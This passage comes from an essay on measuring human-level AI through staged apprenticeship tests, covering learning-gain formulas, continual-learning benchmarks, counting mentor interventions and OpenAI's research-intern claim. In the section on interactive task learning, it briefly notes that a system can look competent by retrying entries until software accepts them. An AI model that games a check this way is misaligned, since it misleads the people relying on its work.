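| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 100 | 27 | 57 |

The scores of zero for storing long-term memories would be a concern for anyone hoping to train an apprentice. The sample tasks for this ability include recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed that week.

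The total of 57 is out of date in late 2026, because the leading models are now far stronger than GPT-5. Scores can become outdated quickly when evaluators grade a battery by hand. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on their website, and a November paper, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), still relied on their scores.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with a precise comparison group and a century of experience in test construction, but objects that it doesn't state whether performance in response to a prompt is enough. This matters for a worker, because a system could answer every question perfectly and still not notice, without being asked, that the rent is overdue.

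In March 2026 Google DeepMind published its own framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It also lists ten abilities, but its list includes attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). Burnell and colleagues would keep the tasks private, have an independent party check them, and give the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system's score for each ability is the percentage of those adults it outperforms.

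The framework specifies how to measure AI systems, but the profiles published with it are for hypothetical ones. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Google announced a public competition to create new tests (Burnell and Kelly, 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI*).

These two batteries treat the tools around a model differently. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long inputs and external search as workarounds that hide a lack of real memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, and judge only what it achieves. The second policy suits an apprenticeship better, because a shop owner doesn't care whether a bookkeeper remembers a rule or looks it up, as long as the bookkeeper follows it. But the evaluator then has to describe the whole system precisely, because different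 software around the same model, Astra, changed its score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 percentage points.

Tugui (2025), in *The Next Question After Turing's Question*, proposes the GROW-AI test, a battery of six games meant to assess whether machines can "grow up". The games range from self-evaluation and ethical judgement to keeping one's balance when pushed, and the system keeps a journal of its decisions throughout. Experts mark each game from 1 to 3, at least ten evaluators repeat the assessment, and the unweighted average of the six game scores gives a "Grow Up Index".

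One game takes a system through ten developmental levels and checks that it retains old skills as it gains new ones. The other games are separate challenges, so the test as a whole resembles the I-athlon more than an apprenticeship. Tugui personally set the weights within each game and describes the proposal as a draft without empirical validation.

### What a combined score hides

Suppose that one system scores 90, 90, 90 and 10 on four tests, and another scores 70 on all of them. Both average 70, although the first is excellent at three things and nearly useless at the fourth. Fourati uses a family of averages to show how much such a weakness matters. For scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the average with exponent *p* is

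*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, in which a high score makes up for a low one. Lower values of *p* give weak scores more influence. As *p* approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. At −1 it gives the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls without limit it approaches the lowest score.

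| Rule | 90, 90, 90, 10 | 70, 70, 70, 70 | A question that the rule suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 70 | 70 | How well does the system do on a typical test from these four areas? |
| Geometric mean | 52 | 70 | How well would it do at jobs that need all four abilities together? |
| Harmonic mean | 30 | 70 | If the scores are working speeds, how fast does it get through equal amounts of all four kinds of work? |
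| Lowest score | 10 | 70 | Does it meet a minimum standard in everything? |

The geometric mean suits combined jobs because chances of success multiply. If the scores are success rates for four independent steps, and a job fails when any step fails, the first system completes about 7% of jobs and the second about 24%. But the first system is the better choice for someone who only needs help with the first three steps.

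Fourati's preferred measure averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. Applied to a slightly different version of the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues, it lowers GPT-5's score from 58 to 24 and GPT-4's from 27 to 7. The drop reflects real unevenness in the models' abilities, but the exact figures depend heavily on how zeros are handled. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with a millionth of a full score, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. Using a hundredth instead would give about 39.

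Fourati also notes that 24 is close to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles. This is weak support, since percentages on different tests have no fixed relation to each other.

Weights raise a similar problem. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that under equal weighting, a system that scores 90% for speed and zero for long-term memory still earns nine points from those two areas. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They warn that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each area along with the total.

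A minimum standard in each area is the best way to judge whether a system is at human level, because human level is about breadth. The median comparison that Burnell and colleagues propose can apply this standard by checking whether a system beats half the human sample on each of the ten abilities. The lowest score alone is a poor measure of progress, though, since it doesn't change until the weakest ability does. It can also be irrelevant to a particular job, since a deaf person may be a superb accountant. Employers deciding what work to give a system should look at its scores on the separate abilities and ignore the total.

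### What stages add

A staged battery follows one system over time, which addresses another of Reynolds' objections, that the battery from Hendrycks and colleagues tests a system only once. It also makes later tests depend on earlier learning, whereas the sections of a fixed battery are usually independent. For example, the apprentice bookkeeper must still follow a filing rule months after learning it as a student. The evaluator can check whether it does, and whether learning about payroll damaged what it knew about invoices.

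Responsibility grows as well. A student loses a mark for a wrong answer, an assistant's mistake wastes the mentor's time, and an autonomous worker's mistake may cost the owner money. The evaluator can find out whether the system checks its work more carefully when more is at stake. An exam question about a large payment doesn't test this well, because the system may recognise that the payment isn't real.

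Stages also combine abilities without a formula. If the system with 90, 90, 90 and 10 has its low score in memory, it will keep asking the mentor the same questions, and its work will suffer at every later stage. A low score in musical judgement would go unnoticed, because the trade doesn't require it. The result is therefore useful to an employer but limited as evidence of human-level AI, so evaluators would have to repeat the process in several quite different trades.

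### What stages give up

A staged test gives up speed, automation and easy repetition. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each of two kinds of software, for twelve combinations. To compare twelve versions of an apprentice, an evaluator would need either twelve mentors, who teach differently, or one mentor who teaches all twelve and gets better at it along the way.

The evaluator can save an AI system at the end of its student stage and send identical copies to several mentors, which is impossible with a human trainee. If the copies do equally well, the result probably doesn't depend much on the mentor. The mentors can't go back to an earlier state, so the evaluator still can't repeat the whole process exactly.

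A long test also risks producing outdated results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that AI is advancing faster than the evaluations meant to measure it. By the end of a year-long apprenticeship, the developer would often have replaced the model being tested. Failures in a long test are also hard to interpret. If the accounts are wrong in the sixth month, the cause may be poor reasoning that week or a bad lesson in the first month.

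Evaluators can reduce these drawbacks by using both kinds of battery. A fixed battery can quickly screen out systems that can't read an invoice, before anyone spends months teaching them. Repeating it with new questions at each stage would also help separate general improvement from what the system learned about one shop. Burnell and colleagues likewise think that tests of separate abilities can't replace trying a system on the complete work it is meant to do.

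### Should people take part?

Adams and colleagues, who propose the I-athlon, disagree with Forbus most sharply about how much people should be involved in the test. They want software to create and mark the tests with as little human involvement as possible. They argue that biased judges made the results of Turing tests unpredictable, and that human judges rewarded deception. They also point out that a test requiring human participants excludes systems that work too fast for people to interact with. Forbus wants people in the test because he is measuring a system's ability to learn from and work with them. From his point of view, removing people to make the scores more reliable would remove much of what he set out to measure.

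Separating the jobs of teacher and marker would resolve part of the disagreement. A bookkeeper can teach the system, and then software can check the finished accounts against the bank records, or accountants who have never met the system can mark them without knowing who prepared them. This would address the worry about biased judges and still keep a person in the test. The test would still be slow, and the I-athlon's designers could reasonably complain that teachers' time is expensive and that their mistakes can affect the score.

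The complaint about fast systems is harder to settle, because the answer depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If a program can check a million transactions while its mentor reads one, a human-paced test will miss most of its ability, and an automatic test is better. But the program may also have to learn from the shop's owner, in ordinary conversation, which transactions were gifts to relatives, and testing whether it can do that requires a person to talk with it.

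## The student stage: testing what a system learns from instruction

At the student stage, a teacher gives the system lessons on something it does not know, using methods that would also work with a human student. An examiner then checks what the system can do. The lessons may include explanations, a textbook chapter, demonstrations, sketches or marked exercises. Retraining a model on a million labelled receipts doesn't count, because no trainee bookkeeper could work through that many.

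### Knowledge and learning

Learning is the change that instruction makes to a system's knowledge, meaning what it can answer or do. A school can often judge learning from a final exam alone because it knows roughly what its pupils knew at the start. If a 12-year-old can explain double-entry bookkeeping after a week of lessons, the lessons are almost certainly the reason. A language model's training text may already have included the explanation, so the model could give the same exam answers with or without the lessons.

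To measure learning, researchers give students one exam before the lessons, the pre-test, and a similar one afterwards, the post-test. This works reasonably well, but students can learn from the pre-test itself, and one exam may be easier than the other. With software, evaluators can avoid both problems by giving the same post-test to two copies of a system, only one of which took the lessons, and comparing their scores.

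The untaught copy is useful even when the teacher invents the material. Suppose a shop files its receipts by supplier and then by date. A model that has not been taught this rule may still guess it because it is sensible. If the untaught copy files 40% of the receipts correctly, only the taught copy's improvement over that score can be attributed to the lessons.

### Normalized gain

Suppose that one system scores 0.90 before its lessons and 0.95 afterwards, and another goes from 0.20 to 0.80. Education researchers often describe such changes by the normalized gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

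*g* = (post − pre) / (1 − pre)

The first system improved by 0.05 out of a possible 0.10, so its gain is 0.5. The second improved by 0.60 out of a possible 0.80, so its gain is 0.75. The first system has the higher final score, so a shop owner who needs the books done tomorrow should pick it. The second has the higher gain, which means it made better use of its lessons.

The physicist Richard Hake designed the measure to compare courses whose students started at different levels. In *Interactive-engagement vs traditional methods*, he applied it to 62 introductory physics courses with 6,542 students. In an example from *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort*, a class whose average rises from 44% to 63% gains 19 of a possible 56 points, a score of 0.34.

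Researchers disagree about whether the measure removes the effect of the starting level. *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) concluded that the measure favours groups with high pre-test scores, and recommended Cohen's *d*, which divides the change in the average by the spread of the scores. *Content Sequencing and its Impact on Student Learning in Electromagnetism* (2019) describes a counterargument that the apparent bias may come from other differences between students, such as their scientific reasoning. It also mentions that researchers have to discard the data of any student with a perfect pre-test score, because the formula would divide by zero.

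This matters here because language models often have high starting scores. On a 20-question exam, the first system above went from 18 correct answers to 19. A single lucky guess could have produced its gain of 0.5, but not the second system's improvement from 4 correct answers to 16. Cohen's *d* isn't an easy substitute, because copies of one model may all score nearly the same, and dividing by that tiny spread makes a small improvement look huge. The best practice is to report the pre-test score, the post-test score and the number of questions alongside the gain.

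A before-and-after comparison also leaves out how the learning happened and how long it lasts. Evaluators can use four other measures to fill in the picture:

- The learning curve plots errors against practice. Two apprentice bookkeepers may both reach 95% after fifty exercises, although one got there after three.
- The amount of instruction is what the teacher had to supply, in minutes, words, demonstrations or corrections.
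- Transfer is success on problems that differ from those in the lessons, such as a refund when the teacher covered only purchases.
- Retention is what remains after a delay, in a new session, and after lessons on other subjects.

### Early electronic students

Forbus's group tested its Companion system with school questions well before language models could pass exams. Forbus and Hinrichs describe two such experiments. In the first, from 2009, a system studied a book chapter about basic machines. The researchers had rewritten the text in simplified English, helped the software interpret it, and drawn sketches in place of the diagrams. The system then correctly answered 12 of the 15 questions at the end of the chapter.

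In the second, from 2016, a Companion interpreted the language without help. It studied instructional analogies for middle-school pupils, again in simplified English with sketches. An instructional analogy explains something unfamiliar by comparing it to something familiar, such as an electric current to water flowing through a pipe. The Companion correctly answered 11 of 14 questions on those topics from New York's Regents examination, a state school exam.

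Neither result comes with a pre-test score. That is less of a problem for a Companion than for a language model, because the Companion's designers supplied its starting knowledge and could inspect it. The small number of questions is a bigger weakness. The system answered 12 of 15 correctly, so its true success rate on questions of this kind could plausibly be from about 50% to 95%.

The US military's research agency, DARPA, planned a much stricter examination. Its Bootstrapped Learning programme aimed to build an "electronic student" that people could teach as they teach each other (Oblinger, *Bootstrapped Learning*, 2006). The research institute SRI International won a $10 million contract to lead the first 15 months of development, according to Nextgov's *DARPA leads new AI research* (2007).

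Each course in the plan was a series of lessons that built from simple ideas to a complex skill. In one example, an intelligence officer teaches a surveillance drone to look for trucks transferring cargo. The officer points out the rear of a truck on the screen, explains that a transfer happens when two trucks park with their rears close together, and demonstrates how to fly into position to photograph the inside.

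The plan had separate teams for the ladders and the learning software, and the programme would keep some ladders hidden until the test. Developers therefore couldn't tailor their software to a particular subject. Between 20 and 40 people would take the same lessons and the same tests as the machine, once without instruction and once after it. The main score was the machine's improvement as a fraction of theirs:

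*p* = (machine after − machine before) / (humans after − humans before)

If people rise from 10 points to 60 and the machine rises from 5 to 35, then *p* is 30/50, or 60%. The score counts only problems from the top rung. A machine that failed a lower rung could look up the answer and continue, so one early failure wouldn't ruin the test. The evaluators would still record how many rungs it solved by itself. A system tested on several ladders would receive its lowest score.

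Comparing how much a machine and people improve after identical lessons is a good way to measure the machine against a human norm. The comparison depends on the lessons being good, because if people barely improve, dividing the machine's improvement by theirs makes even a slight gain look impressive.

In *Learning from Human Teachers* (2010), Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues reported how one program from the project did on lessons that outside researchers had written. The program looked for logical rules that fitted the teacher's examples, and the teacher could add hints about what mattered. To teach what a full fuel tank is, for instance, the teacher might point to the tank's capacity and its current level, so that the program doesn't have to consider the vehicle's colour or tyre pressure.

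With examples and hints, the program learned 56 lessons perfectly, without anyone adjusting its settings between them. With examples alone, an average of 7.6 per concept, its accuracy was 63.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing the hints was a good test, and the result is strong evidence that the program learned from what the teacher told it. However, the teaching was far from natural, because the hints were formal messages that looked more like computer code than speech. The experiment also compared the program only with itself, not with human students as DARPA had planned.

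### Learning what the task is

The program in that experiment learned concepts one at a time. *Interactive Task Learning* (Laird, Gluck and colleagues, 2017), which Forbus co-wrote, set a broader goal. A person teaches an agent a new task through language, gestures, sketches and demonstrations while the agent tries to do it. The agent has to learn what the task is, including its goal, which actions are allowed and how to tell when it has finished, whereas most machine learning improves software's performance on a fixed task.

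Laird and colleagues illustrate the difference with chess. A program that plays on a simulated board may receive a list of legal moves each turn, so it can play legally by choosing at random. With a real board and pieces, it has to know the rules, including when it may castle and when the game is over. Evaluators need to watch for the same problem in other trades. If accounting software rejects any entry that doesn't balance, an apprentice bookkeeper can appear to understand balancing when it has only retried until the software accepted the entry.

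Laird and colleagues also explain that the amount of instruction matters because a human teacher has limited patience. The student should therefore learn something from every explanation, avoid asking questions with obvious answers, and use what it learns immediately. Ideally, teaching the system would take no more effort than teaching a person. The teacher should need no special training and should be able to make mistakes without ruining the lesson.

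In 2017 they thought these demands ruled out deep learning as the core method, because it relied on repeated practice on large datasets. That judgement is now largely out of date. Language models are products of deep learning and needed enormous amounts of data, but once trained they can often apply a new rule after a single explanation. They do this through in-context learning, which means using explanations and examples that are still in their input text.

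### TutorGym

*TutorGym* (Weitekamp, Siddiqui and MacLellan, 2025) tests this ability in software that human students already use. Intelligent tutoring systems break a problem into small steps, such as filling in one box of a fraction calculation, and give a hint or a correction at each step. TutorGym connects AI agents to tutoring systems covering 223 subject areas, mostly in mathematics. An agent can act as the student or the tutor.

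The language models Haiku 3.5 and GPT-4o acted as students, working through problems in 30 areas for which the experimenters had records from 192 human learners. The tutoring system marked each answer, and the experimenters added the step, the answer and the mark to the model's input for later problems. If a model couldn't give the next step, the system supplied the correct one. The input had room for about 20 to 30 past examples, so the oldest dropped out as new ones were added. Each model went through the course five times, with 3 to 10 problems per area.

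Both models produced learning curves much like the average human curve, with errors falling at a similar rate from one problem to the next. Weitekamp and colleagues suspect, however, that the models mainly learned where to type the answers and in what order, because they had seen more mathematics during training than a person could do in a lifetime. A model's errors may fall because it has worked out which box holds the denominator, rather than because it has understood how to add fractions, as a 14-year-old might. To distinguish these two kinds of learning, an evaluator could first let the model practise on the same screen with trivial sums and then begin the real lessons. If its errors hardly fell during the lessons, it had already known the mathematics.

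The experimenters also point out that in-context learning is arguably not learning, because nothing in the model changes permanently, whereas the human students could still remember some of what they had learned the next day.

In the other half of the experiment, four language models acted as tutors and had to judge whether a student's step was right and supply a correct next step. The best model on each of the three tutoring platforms gave a correct next step 52% to 71% of the time, depending on the platform. No model recognised more than half of the wrong steps, the share expected from a coin toss.

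That last figure slightly understates the best models, since a tutor who approves nearly everything will miss mistakes but also recognise most good work. Averaging a model's success rates on right and wrong steps corrects for this, and guessing then scores 50%. On one platform, Haiku 3.5 approved 92% of the right steps but caught only 11% of the wrong ones, for an average of 52%. On another, Sonnet 3.5 averaged 67%, so it could tell right steps from wrong ones to some extent, but not well enough to mark homework. All four models date from 2024, and current ones are far stronger. The test also covers only the tutor's judgements, not whether a student learns from them.

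### Learning from new texts and from experience

Later benchmarks (standard sets of tests for comparing AI systems) try to prevent a model from relying on prior knowledge by giving it material that it can't have seen in training. *CL-bench* (2026) contains 500 texts with new knowledge and 1,899 tasks that require the model to apply it. GPT-5.1, the best model in the original experiment, solved 23.7% of the tasks. The benchmark tests whether a model can use new knowledge while it has the text, but not whether it remembers that knowledge afterwards.

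*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether systems improve over a series of related problems. Continual learning means improving through a sequence of experiences while keeping what was useful from earlier ones. In one of the six tasks, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The system can look things up 15 times per question and scores higher the fewer lookups it needs, so remembering these quirks helps it score higher. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns get a new format, so some of what the system has learned is no longer correct.

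Each system ran twice, once with its memory of earlier questions and once starting afresh every time. The forgetful run takes the place of the pre-test in the formula for normalized gain:

gain = (score with memory − score without memory) / (maximum score − score without memory)

This is the untaught-copy method, and it also controls for the difficulty of the questions, because both runs use the same ones. The table gives some of the results. The second column shows performance against a common baseline, GPT-5.4 without memory, and the third shows how much the system's own memory helped it.

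| System | Performance | Gain from memory | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full history | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| GPT-5.4, full history | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, full history | 10.2% | 19.5% | $49.60 |
| GPT-5.4, notepad | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| GPT-5.4, "playbook" memory | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, notepad | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.50 |

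The two systems with notepads show the same pattern as the invented example above. GPT-5.4 performed slightly better than Sonnet, though the difference was within the margin of error, while Sonnet learned much more from its experience.

Systems that kept the full history of their work generally did better than those using elaborate memory software. Asawa and colleagues found that systems kept to early mistakes after feedback had contradicted them, and stored general rules based on coincidences. They also separated the gain into what carried over when the situation changed and what the system learned after the change. Sonnet with a notepad carried over the most, while GPT-5.4 with its full history carried over almost nothing and had to learn again each time. A bookkeeper who learned like GPT-5.4 would do well by the end of the week but need the same lessons again in the next shop.

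The systems in this experiment have to discover the quirks for themselves, without a teacher. The sequences also contain only tens of problems, so they can't show what a system will remember after a year.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is closer to an apprentice's work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 job scenarios, each with five assignments, with later ones building on earlier ones. In one scenario, a company has built its chips around an old version of a processor design. The agent first lists the fixes that have appeared since. It later uses that list to diagnose a faulty counter, patch the design, obtain security approval and write a notice for customers. The agent can carry notes and reusable instructions between assignments and between scenarios, but the model itself stays fixed.

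An agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. In one version of the exam, it gets a single attempt at each. In the other, an agent that fails learns which broad category of requirements it missed and may try once more. The feedback and second attempt raised the share of assignments completed by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of model and software. The best system, Opus 5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, completed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the scenarios.

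These figures may understate how much of the work was good, because an assignment has 27 requirements on average and missing one means failing. An agent that met each requirement 99% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about 76% of the assignments it attempted. Because one failure also forfeits the rest of the scenario, it would complete only about 48% of all assignments and about 26% of the scenarios, close to the best system's results. This calculation is only an illustration, since real mistakes tend to come in clusters.

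The 5.3 points are also hard to interpret as learning, because the agents received feedback and a second attempt together, and the second attempt alone may have improved their scores. Comparing them with agents that get a second attempt without feedback would separate the two effects. The exam also allows evaluators to start an agent at a later assignment with the necessary files already prepared. They could compare that agent with one that had done the earlier work to measure directly what experience added.

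### Must human-level AI keep learning on the job?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in the essay *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (June 2025) that the lack of continual learning was a huge obstacle to AI's usefulness at work. A model might do a task better than an average person on the first attempt, but a user couldn't coach it to improve as an employer would a new employee. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong, and he argued that no beginner could learn to play well from such notes.

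By the definition of human-level AI as able to learn a broad range of human tasks as well as perform them, a system that couldn't learn new ones would fall short however much it knew. The difficult question is whether a fixed model with a good set of notes counts as able to learn. *Continual Learning Exam* gives a formula that makes the choice clear:

(θₙ₊₁, *s*ₙ₊₁) = *U*ₙ(θₙ, *s*ₙ, *e*ₙ)

Here θ stands for the model's internal settings, *s* for what the surrounding software stores, and *e* for the latest experience. The rule *U* turns the old θ and *s* into new ones. When developers keep the model fixed, only *s* changes. Either change counts as learning in the exam, but Weitekamp and colleagues hesitate to call it learning when the model stays the same.

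The broader definition is better for an apprenticeship, for the same reason that it makes sense to test a model together with its tools. The evaluator should therefore close the session, wait, and test the complete system with whatever storage it normally has. If the developer or teacher has to paste the lesson back in, the system hasn't retained it.

Evidence suggests that stored notes can work. *Learning on the Job* (2026) concludes that agents get enough feedback in their ordinary work to learn from it, even when the model stays fixed. Notes from one model also helped others, so a company could pass on one agent's experience to all its agents. People can't do this, so when an experienced bookkeeper retires, the company loses most of that experience. Patel's saxophone students also get only the notes, but a language model can read a thousand pages of them before its first attempt.

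A system can also retrieve a stored lesson for a task it doesn't fit. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that learns a rule for one type of program repair and later receives it in its instructions for another. Similarly, a bookkeeper with a shared memory might apply a bakery's tax rule to a bookshop. This problem and the stale beliefs that Asawa and colleagues observed suggest that much of the difficulty is deciding which notes to use and when to discard them.

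In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel had previously thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

That progress is good evidence that a system can do some expert work without learning on the job. It is weaker evidence about most other jobs, because a mathematician's essential knowledge is largely in print, and others can check a proof without knowing the person who wrote it. Other jobs require knowledge that no textbook contains, such as which of a shop's suppliers always sends the invoice twice. But better AI researchers might solve the problem of continual learning, in which case its absence today would be little evidence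 of what systems will lack in 2030.

The remaining part of Patel's original argument is about skills that are hard to write down, and the student stage can test it. A teacher could give a system one lesson on an explicit rule, such as which expenses need a receipt, and another on a matter of judgement, such as how firmly to word a reminder to a customer who pays late. A month later, the evaluator would examine the system in a new session, alongside human trainees who had taken the same lessons. If the system kept the rule but lost the judgement while the trainees kept both, notes would be a poor substitute for the way the trainees learn. If the system also kept both, an employer would have little reason to care that the underlying model had never changed.

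## The assistant stage: testing joint work under a mentor

At the assistant stage, a mentor sets a real task, the system does part of the work, and the mentor may step in at any point. The apprentice bookkeeper, for instance, might have until Friday to enter the week's receipts. An intervention is any time a person corrects, redirects or takes over from the system during a task.

The assistant stage tests whether the mentor is better off with the assistant than without it, whereas the student stage tested what the lessons had added. A success rate can't show this, because a patient mentor can make almost any job succeed by doing most of it.

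### What to record besides success

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on both the code they produce and how much correction they need from the user. It contains 109 programming tasks reconstructed from 11,260 recorded sessions between real users and agents. A language model plays the user, following what the original user wanted. After each of the agent's turns, this simulated user either stays silent or sends a message, for example to redirect the agent or add a requirement. The test scores the final code against a fixed list of weighted goals and separately counts the user's corrections, with gentle nudges counting for less. Stronger agents generally succeeded more often and needed fewer corrections, but two agents can earn the same score for their code even when one of them needed constant reminders.

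A one-word answer and an hour of help each count as one intervention, so the evaluator also needs to know how long each one lasted and what kind it was. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) reports both. While AI agents translated six programs from one programming language to another, the user stepped in 29 times, for about five minutes each time, or nearly two and a half hours in total. The user gave only advice in plain language and wrote no code. Ten of the interventions clarified the task, six corrected an agent that had gone off track, and three dealt with technical faults such as an agent running out of time.

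Some interventions are the mentor's fault. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), people asked an agent to buy toothpaste without naming a brand, then stopped it when it chose one they didn't want. They also stepped in to fix mistakes, and sometimes took over early because they feared a mistake they couldn't undo. An evaluator who counts all these interventions alike will blame the assistant for vague instructions and nervous mentors. But a good assistant might have asked which brand to buy, so the evaluator should also log the assistant's questions, since a quick one can prevent a much longer correction.

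The count also depends on who answers the questions. In the translation project, the agents raised 125 problems, and another AI agent, acting for the user, dealt with 96 of them, so only 29 reached a person. It seems fair to treat that extra agent as part of the assistant, since it saved the user's time, but the evaluator has to report that it was used. Otherwise a system with such a filter will look far more capable than the same system without one.

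Review time is easier to overlook because it may leave no record. A bookkeeper who reads 200 entries and changes none has still spent an hour checking the assistant's work.

Finally, the evaluator records whether the mentor has to make the same correction twice. According to *From Watching to Steering* (2026), coding work often involves recurring patterns of failure, yet current agents rarely learn from earlier interactions. The evaluator can write down the rule behind each correction, such as "fuel for the van goes under vehicle costs", and then count later chances to apply it. If ten more fuel receipts arrive and the mentor has to correct three of them, the repeat rate is 30%. Dividing by the number of chances matters because the assistant can't repeat the mistake in a month with no fuel receipts.

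### Two assistants with the same success rate

Suppose that a task takes a mentor 240 minutes alone. Two assistants each succeed 80% of the time, and the mentor redoes the whole task when they fail. Assistant A needs 10 minutes of supervision per task, including review, and Assistant B needs 90. The mentor's average time per task is

cost = *s* + (1 − *p*) × *T*

where *s* is the supervision time, *p* the success rate and *T* the time the mentor would need alone.

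| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Supervision | 10 min | 90 min |
| Redoing failures, on average | 48 min | 48 min |
| Mentor's total time, on average | 58 min | 138 min |
| Time saved out of 240 min | 182 min | 102 min |

A and B have the same success rate, but the mentor spends more than twice as much time on B as on A. Even if B never failed, the mentor would still spend 90 minutes on each task.

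Under this formula, an assistant saves time only if *s* is less than *p* × *T*. For this task the limit is 192 minutes, so both assistants save time. On a one-hour task the limit falls to 48 minutes, so if B still needed 90 minutes of supervision, the mentor would be better off working alone.

The formula works only if the mentor notices every failure. Suppose A's mentor checks too quickly and misses half of them. The mentor then redoes only one task in ten, and the average time per task falls from 58 minutes to 34. A looks even better, although one finished task in ten is wrong. Someone other than the mentor therefore has to check a sample of the finished work, preferably some weeks later, when hidden errors have had time to show up.

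An average over one month can also be unfair to an assistant that is still learning. B's 90 minutes might be mostly explanations it will never need again. If its supervision fell to 5 minutes the next month, its total time per task would be 53 minutes, which is better than A's. The evaluator should plot supervision time week by week, as a teacher plots errors against practice.

### OpenAI's research intern

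In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It announced that it had met this goal in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September. The company's definition of the intern describes an assistant: a system that "can carry out" clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

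The figure that attracted most attention was 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation, as of mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time. Running time measures use, so an agent that spends the night on a hopeless experiment adds as much to the figure as one that spends the same time finding a bug. Researchers also often run several agents at once. The figure therefore doesn't mean that each human researcher has gained the equivalent of three more, although it may sound that way, as Jungco (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. It is good evidence that OpenAI's staff rely heavily on agents, but it gives no estimate of *s*, *p* or *T*.

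The findings on interventions are more useful. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. The rest involved none, which is impressive for tasks of that length. But "at least one intervention" could mean anything from a ten-second reply to an afternoon of repairs, so the result fits Assistant A and Assistant B equally well. OpenAI added that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, so the multi-day tasks that the definition also includes probably need more help.

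OpenAI also sorted its agents' text by type of work. Every category had grown since January, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. Share of text is an imperfect measure of importance, since a one-page plan can direct a month of programming. It is still plausible that the agents do little high-level planning, because OpenAI says that people set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

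OpenAI measured success rates with an automated classifier, an AI agent that judged the outcome of each session. The rates generally rose between January and July, but they exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can change the result a good deal. If the classifier marks 60 of 100 tasks as successes, 15 as failures and 25 as uncertain, leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 60 out of 75, or 80%. The true rate could be anything from 60% to 85%, even if every other judgement is correct. Readers could work out this range if OpenAI published the number of uncertain cases.

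### Who should grade an intern?

Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had met the goal according to its own metrics. Assessing its own work doesn't make OpenAI's claim false. The company has records of its researchers' work that outsiders lack, and it published the finding about interventions, which a company interested only in publicity might have left out.

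The more serious problem is that the definition has no pass mark. A system that "can carry out" a task might succeed nineteen times in twenty or only once in a while, and it might need ten minutes of the mentor's time or three hours. When the same company chooses the threshold after seeing the results, nobody can tell whether the system would have failed a test set in advance. The wording of a goal can also shift. In March, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the target as an "autonomous" intern. An intern that works under human direction is a more modest achievement, although the difference may only reflect the journalist's choice of word.

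An outside evaluator could fix most of this without seeing every secret project. The company would publish its threshold before the test, including a limit on supervision time. Independent researchers would then grade a random sample of sessions without knowing the classifier's results, and record how long the human researchers spent on each session. To make the comparison with human interns that the word "intern" suggests, the evaluator would also have to give some human interns the same tasks.

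### Trials with working developers

OpenAI's figures can't show how long its researchers would have needed without AI. METR, best known for estimating the length of tasks that AI systems can finish alone, has tried to measure this directly for software developers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours on average. For almost every task, a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI. They had described each task before the toss, so AI could not change what they set out to do.

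Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

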